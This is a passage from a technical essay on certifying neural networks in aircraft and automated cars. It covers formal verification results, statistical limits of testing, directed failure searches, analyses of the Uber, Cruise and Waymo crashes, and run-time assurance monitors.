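where f is the network. A program that tries to settle this question is called a verifier. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or no answer. A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer when given enough time.

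Take a toy controller that receives two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons,

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and its output is a turn rate of y = z₁ + z₂ degrees per second. The turn rate must never exceed 3.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0 and 2. The method therefore bounds their sum, y, between 0 and 4, which is too wide to prove the limit. But y never exceeds 2, because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The bound is too loose because the method treats the two neurons as if they varied independently.

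Splitting the inputs at x₂ = 0 helps. If x₂ lies between 0 and 1, z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. If x₂ lies between −1 and 0, z₁ is at most 1 and z₂ is at most 2, so y is again at most 3. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Another remedy is to keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For h between −2 and 2, ReLU(h) never lies above the straight line 1 + h/2. Therefore

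y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 2 + x₁ ≤ 3

Here x₂ cancels out, and the proof needs no splitting. The best current verifiers compute straight-line bounds on a graphics processor and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

Splitting can double the number of cases for each neuron whose input may be positive or negative, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases in practice, but no known method avoids this growth for every network.

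### From Reluplex to current verifiers

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large tables of precomputed advice. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It returns five scores, and the lowest determines whether the aircraft should turn, in which direction and how sharply.

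In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a verifier called Reluplex. One property requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

The same networks now serve as a routine test in an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on these and some larger networks.

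| Network | Numbers in one input | Property | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu controllers | 5 | No advice of a forbidden kind | 186 | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| Taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 4 | Output stays close to a linear model | 60 | 59 proved, 1 violated |
| Small YOLO detector | 8,112 | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 72 | 66 proved, 6 unsettled |
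| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 18 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | Label survives small pixel changes | 45 | 36 violated, 9 unsettled |

VGG16 has 138 million weights, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. Durand and colleagues' 2023 description of formal verifiers as limited to small networks is therefore out of date. Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. On a set of image classifiers trained to resist small changes, the winner settled only 38 of 60 queries, though the organisers had deliberately included hard ones.

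For a controller, such a proof is strong evidence because it covers every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, including those no tester would think of. A counterexample is also useful because an engineer can replay it. However, a proof covers only the specified property. The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern a single piece of advice, so they do not guarantee that two aircraft stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next.

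### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complex program and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Some false proofs may have gone unnoticed, because the competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. On a benchmark of two small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack succeeded, so few counterexamples were available to expose a false proof.

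In the long term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. A certifier could then rely on a small checking program instead of reviewing the whole verifier.

### Ideal arithmetic and the installed network

Verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that bounds that are correct for the ideal network can fail to contain the output of the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of the arithmetic operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

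Normally, only a malicious developer would build such a network. In an ordinary network, rounding shifts the output only slightly, and the shift matters mainly when the proof has almost no margin. For the toy controller, a manufacturer could prove a limit of 2.99 degrees per second and then show separately that rounding adds less than 0.01. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because developers can bound its rounding errors.

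The competition had the same problem with counterexamples. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on one fixed software version, and a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it broke the property exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results with other software.

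### Why cameras are harder

The precondition for an ACAS Xu property is a list of ranges, such as a distance below a certain value and a heading within a few degrees of straight ahead. Each number has a physical meaning, so an engineer can check whether the ranges describe the intended situation.

A proof about a pedestrian detector needs a precondition such as "the image contains a pedestrian". Nobody can write that as a condition on pixel values, just as nobody can specify every way a runway may look. Anyone who could define exactly which images contain a pedestrian would already have a program that recognises pedestrians and would not need the network.

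*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, gives both precise and vague requirements for a detector of airport signs. The detector must recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high and process an image within 100 milliseconds. It must also work in "normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility", which a tester can interpret but a verifier cannot. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treated the training images as part of the requirements and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. They trained and tested the detector on 500 synthetic images, supplemented by about 50 real ones.

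Without that definition, verifiers start from a single photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, ε. For the vision transformers in the competition, ε was 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale. When a real camera moves, pixels on the edge of an object can change by a hundred steps or more. The proof doesn't cover changes that large, and the next photograph needs its own proof.

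Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. In the MetaRoom benchmark, each pixel's range of values comes from moving a simulated camera through an indoor scene. The winner proved 93 of 100 queries and found counterexamples for six. But the movements were smaller than the vibration of a camera on a parked aircraft with its engine running. For example, the simulated camera moved a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or rotated by 0.00025 degrees.

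### Closing the loop around TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A controller then steers the aircraft back.

In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network that generates images of the taxiway. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. Joining it to the controller produces a network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, which verifiers handle easily. Nine of the competing tools settled all 60 queries about it. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce, but they do not cover wet taxiways with reflections if it never produces them.

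A different approach replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a few classes. It uses 11,108 test samples to count how often TaxiNet estimates each class when the aircraft is actually in a given class. For example, if TaxiNet estimates "left" for 10 of 1,000 images taken on the right of the centreline, that error has a probability of 1% in the table. Software then combines the table with the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far.

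This analysis examines where the aircraft goes, which is what matters for safety. A single wrong estimate may do no harm because the next one corrects it. The analysis is weakest in its assumption about how errors follow one another. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds separate tables for bright and dark conditions and compares them with a pooled table, in which the lighting is in effect chosen at random again at every step.

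Suppose, as an invented example, that TaxiNet is wrong on 20% of dark images and on no bright ones, half of all taxi runs take place in the dark, and five wrong estimates in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. The pooled table gives an error rate of 10%, so the probability of five given estimates all being wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Separate tables for dark and bright images give ½ × 0.2⁵, or 16 in 100,000. Even this is too low if errors cluster within a dark run, for example because the same shadow stays in view. In the worst case, one wrong estimate means that the next four are also wrong, and the probability is 10%.

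The table also depends on where the test images came from. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs, computes a worst-case probability that the system meets its safety requirement, and then addresses this dependence by checking the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. The calculation is rigorous, but its conclusion can still be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative.

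### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound on p, an engineer looks for the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Under this rule, known as the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give a bound of about 1%. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

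The next table applies the rule to civil aviation's probability limits, which depend on the severity of the failure. It assumes a test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 100 years |
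| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several independently written versions of a program and taking a vote. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours and their failures were independent, all three would fail together in one hour in a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing by testing that the failures are independent would take as many hours as testing the whole system. The same objection applies to voting among neural networks trained on the same data.

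In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. A fleet can measure the rates of non-fatal crashes much sooner because they are far more common, but those rates are only indirect evidence about deaths.

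### What counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes independent trials, so it is easy to misuse with images. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images to test their runway detector. If the detector found the runway in every one, the rule would seem to put the failure probability below 0.09%. But the images came from only nine flights, and images from the same landing share the runway, the light and the weather. If the nine landings are the independent trials, the exact bound is 28%. The right bound probably lies between these figures. The requirement is one failure in 10,000 approaches, and to support that by counting alone, a developer needs about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

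### Starting from prior evidence

A developer usually knows something about a system before the first test flight, and Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge. The developer states how probable each failure rate seems before testing, and the test results then update these probabilities. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that common default choices can make the result dangerously optimistic when tests produce few or no failures.

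They propose conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer makes only a limited claim, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and the method assumes the worst about everything left open. Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most p, where p is larger than ε. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly ε if the claim is true and just above p if it is false. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is

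θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the starting confidence.

For the runway detector, p is 1 in 10,000. If the developer starts with 90% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 clean approaches raise the confidence to about 96%. The rule of three would require 30,000 approaches for 95%. With a starting confidence of 50%, the same 10,000 approaches give only 71%. Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the starting claim, so a certifier has to examine the evidence for it.

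Zhao and colleagues would base the claim on evidence from development, including proofs of robustness and theoretical limits on how much worse a network performs on new data. For conventional software, an assessor may have some confidence that the program contains no faults. This is harder to argue for a detector, because some errors are unavoidable. For example, even people may disagree about what a distant aircraft is when it covers only two pixels.

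The method does not make a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour practical to verify by testing. Suppose the developer starts with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and the aircraft then fly a million hours without a failure. Confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ rises to only 90.01%, because a system with a rate slightly above the limit would almost certainly have passed the same test.

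### When the network or its surroundings change

All these calculations assume a constant failure probability. According to Zhao and colleagues, this means that neither the system nor its environment changes.

Retraining breaks the first condition because it introduces new errors, so failure-free hours from the old network do not automatically count for the new one. In 2023 the cargo airline linked to the runway detector's developer operated more than 400 flights a week, a rate at which 30,000 approaches take nearly a year and a half. A developer that retrained the detector every six months would never complete the test.

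A proof also applies to only one set of weights, but it can be repeated quickly for a new set. The full set of ACAS Xu queries takes at most six hours under the competition's time limits, and the best tools finish most of the queries in seconds. A new version of the competition's specification language can also describe properties that involve two networks, so a developer could check whether the outputs of an old and a new controller ever differ by more than a set amount. If the difference is proved to be small, much of the earlier test evidence should remain valid. For a camera detector, the developer can rerun all stored images and simulations on the new version, but no comparable proof covers images that were not stored.

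A change in the surroundings breaks the second condition. The overall failure probability is an average over conditions,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where w is the share of operation in each condition and p is the failure probability there. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of approaches in snow and never otherwise, and 1% of approaches take place in snow. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the requirement. If the same aircraft moves to an airport where 30% of approaches take place in snow, the rate becomes 30 in 10,000, although neither the network nor its behaviour in snow has changed.

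Developers can guard against this by reporting a separate rate for each condition, so that an operator can recalculate the average. Each condition then needs enough trials of its own. At the first airport, 30,000 approaches without a failure would include only about 300 in snow, which supports an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in snow. Zhao and colleagues cite extensions of their method that allow for changing conditions or a changing system, but they list both kinds of change as open challenges.

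### Directed search for failures

Random testing mostly covers easy cases. A directed search uses the results so far to choose the next test. If the weights are available, a program can use the gradient to change the pixels in the direction that most reduces the network's score for the correct answer. For a complete system in a simulator, Durand and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely sequences of events that end in failure.

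For their runway detector they used a method that also estimates the failure probability, called Bayesian safety validation. They described each situation by two numbers, the distance to the runway (0 to 4 nautical miles) and the angle of descent (1 to 7 degrees, usually close to 3), and specified how often each value occurs. The method then works in a loop:

1. It picks a distance and an angle, and a simulator provides the view of the runway.
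2. The detector processes the image and either finds the runway or misses it.
3. A simple statistical model, called a surrogate, uses all results so far to predict the chance of failure at every other distance and angle.
4. The method picks the next point where it expects to learn most, for example near the boundary between success and failure.

Such a search visits dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, so the estimate has to correct for this. If q(x) is how often the search samples situation x and p(x) is how often it occurs, then

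P ≈ (1/N) × Σ Iᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of samples and Iᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure in a situation that was sampled 100 times too often counts as a hundredth of a failure. The samples can come from the surrogate, which costs almost nothing to run.

Durand and colleagues stopped after 33 rounds to show what a developer can do with a bad result. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. One remedy is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the limit. The developers could also improve the network, but the certification team should tell them only what kind of situation caused the failures, so that they cannot train on the test images. Some of the simulated points can then be checked in real flights.

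The example shows how quickly a search can find a weak region, but it is not evidence for a rate of one in 10,000. The search covers only two dimensions, so it cannot reveal that the detector fails on wet runways at sunset. A small failure region may also lie between the sampled points, where the surrogate predicts success. The estimate is for a randomly chosen position, while a real approach passes through all distances. If the detector always failed beyond 3 miles, every approach from 4 miles would include a failure. The requirement must therefore define how many missed images, and at what distance, make an approach a failure.

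### When a search finds nothing

A search can prove that a network fails on a particular input, but a search that finds no failure may have missed one. In the competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples by following gradients, missed nine of the 47 violations in the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs.

The organisers also included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 queries, some with counterexamples that the designers hid from gradient searches. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45, so an engineer who relied on the gradient search alone would have had no evidence that these counterexamples existed.

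Developers can test their own searches the same way. They can train a detector to have planted faults, such as missing every aircraft in front of a particular kind of cloud, and have a separate team look for them without being told what they are. If the team finds only five of ten planted faults, then finding none in the real detector is weak evidence that it has none. Even if the team finds all ten, faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones.

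## Accident investigations and track tests

Automated cars record what they detect and how they respond, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash to a tenth of a second. In the best-documented American cases, these records show how the surrounding software's handling of a network's wrong or unstable output led to a collision, but not why the network produced that output. Unlike accidents, track tests can be repeated, but the outside researchers who ran the best-known ones could not see the cars' internal data.

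### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published the system's record of it. Most of the labels in that record came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

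| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
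| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected her and hit her at 39 mph.

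The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system predicted it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds, but the system lost the evidence of her sideways movement each time it changed her label.

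The system never labeled her a pedestrian, though that label might have helped. It gave pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their movement if the label lasted.

Once the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false detections could make the car brake violently. The system used the second to check the hazard and look for another path. The operator could also take over during this time, but no alarm sounded. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision.

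The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the system detected the emergency. Braking at the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to just under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because most of the time available for braking had passed during the four seconds when the system predicted the wrong path.

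The operator could have prevented the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely reviewed videos of its operators.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's, and because the car's brake unit had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo simulated what this system would have done for 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation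 assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, obtained similar results on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

### Locating the fault and checking the repair

The perception system produced the unstable label, but the rest of the failure came from rules that an engineer can read and change, such as discarding the object's history after a new label or delaying braking for a second.

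The NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label partly to a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere it states that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them jaywalking as a goal, and it calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system. It does not trace the missing label to anything inside a network, and its explanation would not tell a developer which training images were missing.

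After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when the object's label changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It removed the delay and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

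The simulation suggests that the new software would have handled that scene. However, the company ran the simulation itself. The result also doesn't show which change prevented the collision, because the software had been changing for six months. A more informative test would feed the original sequence of wrong labels into the new path predictor. If the predictor still anticipated the crossing, the repair would work even when the network misidentified a pedestrian.

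### Three cars of the same model

A single accident cannot show how much a system's behaviour varies. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (2020), Bauchwitz and Cummings rented three 2018 Model 3 cars from private owners and put each through four tests, with ten runs per test. Three of the tests used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires an attentive driver.

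In the highway test, the driver let go of the wheel at 70 mph and touched it only in response to the car's prompts. In the lane-shift test, cones blocked the right lane of a track, and a yellow line led from it into the middle lane. In the lane-departure test, the driver used only cruise control and nudged the car towards the edge of the track, where the car should have steered itself back. In the curve test, the lane markings ended before two sharp bends and the driver ignored every alert.

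| Measure | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: hands-off intervals that ended in unsafe driving | 0 of 62 | 7 of 23 | 0 of 64 |
| Lane shift: runs in which the car steered clear of the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Lane shift: runs with an alert | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lane departure: runs with neither alarm nor steering | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curve: distance into the bends at the first alert | 628 to 1,253 feet | 43 to 1,255 feet | 610 to 1,246 feet |

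Car 2 swerved from side to side on the highway and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. The driver did not switch Autopilot back on after a failure, so seven of the car's ten highway runs ended with one.

In the curve test, Car 2 gave its first alert near the start of the bends in five runs and about a quarter of a mile later in the other five. The timing of the later alerts hardly varied. The second came 10 seconds after the first, and the third usually came 5 seconds after that. The alert sequence probably runs on a conventional timer, while its start depends on when the vision system's confidence in its lane estimate drops too low. All 30 runs ended in a safe stop.

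The study's design could not separate several possible causes of the differences between cars. The cars ran different software versions, and the study's main text and appendix disagree about which version ran in which test. Car 2 had a newer computer and all-wheel drive, and it had received an update the evening before testing began. Each car was also tested on different days, in different sunlight. Separating these causes would require running the same software on all three cars in the same light, then changing one factor at a time.

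Differences in software version or hardware cannot easily explain variation within one car during one session. Changes in light, small differences in the car's position and numerical variation in its computer are all possible causes. Bauchwitz and Cummings filmed the road with their own cameras and had no recordings of the network's inputs and outputs, so they could not replay the inputs to tell these causes apart.

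Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of a car's failure probability. If a car avoids the cones in all ten, the upper 95% confidence bound on that probability is still 26%. The software is now more than six years old, so the results do not describe current Teslas, but they show why an authority shouldn't assume that one test car represents every car of the same model and year. Bauchwitz and Cummings point out that vehicle certification does not consider variation between such cars.

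### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the redacted version of that review.

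The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. When she entered the crosswalk ahead, a learned model predicted that she would leave the taxi's lane in time, and the taxi more than doubled its speed while she crossed that lane. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The taxi's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users.

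The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. About a second after that collision, the taxi lost track of her and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its first braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

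The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over a twentieth of a second after the taxi had stopped. It also did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. A slipping wheel finally triggered a restricted driving mode, which stopped the taxi. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

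Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Koopman's timeline suggests that this was true only until shortly after the Nissan hit her. A certifier also needs the later part of the timeline, because that is when the taxi had to react.

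Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman instead describes functional insufficiencies, which the SOTIF standard covers. He attributes the misdiagnosis of the impact partly to the taxi's body, which blocked the lidar's view of the area close to the car. The blocked view doesn't explain why the label appeared and disappeared while the woman was still several metres ahead.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The company said the new software would have kept the taxi stationary in the October crash, and estimated that without the change a similar accident might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The update addressed the dragging but not the car's loss of tracking before the impact. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, before the cars had returned to driverless operation, so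 there is no record of how the update performed in normal service.

The case also shows how much regulators depend on the company for evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, investigating for Cruise, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. According to the report Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, the firm could not conclusively determine which video Cruise had shown the department.

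### Recalls and federal investigations

Faults that recur across a fleet are easier to investigate than single crashes. In December 2023, two Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo concluded that its software had mispredicted the pickup's path. Both taxis ran the same software and made the same mistake in nearly the same situation, so the collisions were about as close to a repeated experiment as field data usually provide.

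The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for this kind of repetition in an investigation of Tesla that it opened in October 2025. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars and examined reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. Several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA worked with state authorities to assess whether the behaviour was repeatable. Tesla then acted to address the problem at that intersection. This may stop the violations there, but it is weak evidence about how the software behaves at other intersections unless Tesla can show that it removed a general cause.

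In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars after at least 16 low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It had installed the corrective update months earlier, so the fleet's later driving could be used to test the fix. An authority would need to know how often the cars had encountered such barriers before and after the update.

In the autumn of 2025, cameras on the Austin, Texas, school district's buses recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, but the cameras recorded more violations. Waymo filed a recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The footage was valuable because the district collected it independently of Waymo. It showed that the update had not fully fixed the problem, which Waymo's simulations had apparently not revealed.

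In some cases the company also supplies the comparison with a human driver. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo stated that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation. Even if the model is right, the comparison starts when the child became visible, and a careful driver near a school might already have been going more slowly.

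### Crash rates

Automated cars can have a good overall record despite such failures. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

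These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, and they are relevant to whether a city should allow the cars. The mileage is still too small to compare deaths precisely. It also covers several software versions, so the result applies to a changing fleet rather than one fixed network.

Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report known crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles driven with the automation on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. Rates that a manufacturer publishes voluntarily may mix different roads and car models. If drivers use the automation mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, it will look safer than it is.

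A low crash rate also doesn't show which situations a car handles badly. Suppose human drivers have 200 injury crashes and an automated fleet has 40 over the same distance. The fleet's rate is 80% lower whether its 40 crashes have 40 unrelated causes or ten of them come from one fault that recurs whenever a certain kind of barrier blocks the road. In the second case, a certifier could require a repair or keep the cars off those roads, but the crash rate alone would give the certifier no reason to look for the fault. A car that illegally passes a school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless it hits someone.

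Accident investigations have the opposite bias, because they begin with severe outcomes. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The labels may have flickered on many of those trips without consequence, but how often cannot be determined from the crash record alone. Between September 2016 and the fatal crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, someone vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, an operator swerved into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic. An analyst with only that record would have had little reason to test how the system handled a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block.

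## Experiments with monitors, backup controllers and redundant networks

Nobody can list in advance every situation in which a network will fail, so many engineers accept that it will make errors and build a simpler system around it to limit the effects of those errors. This works well when the danger depends on something the vehicle can measure in another way, such as its own position. It works much less well for objects that only the network is used to detect.

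### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets an untrusted function control the aircraft for as long as a trusted monitor finds its behaviour safe. The idea goes back at least to 1998, when Seto and colleagues described it for control systems under the name Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain a newer version with four trusted parts around the network:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data for validity and consistency before the other trusted parts use them.
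2. A safety monitor continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the network's output, with fixed limits.
3. A switch normally passes on the network's command. If the monitor detects a violation, the switch passes on the backup's command instead.
4. A backup controller, which the standard calls a recovery function, keeps the aircraft in a safe state. It may perform less well than the network, but it has to work everywhere the network operates.

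The current edition of ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a function during its design. With run-time assurance, a manufacturer could use a network that lacks the usual DO-178C records and improve it after certification with little further approval work. ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but expects it may also suit parts of crewed ones.

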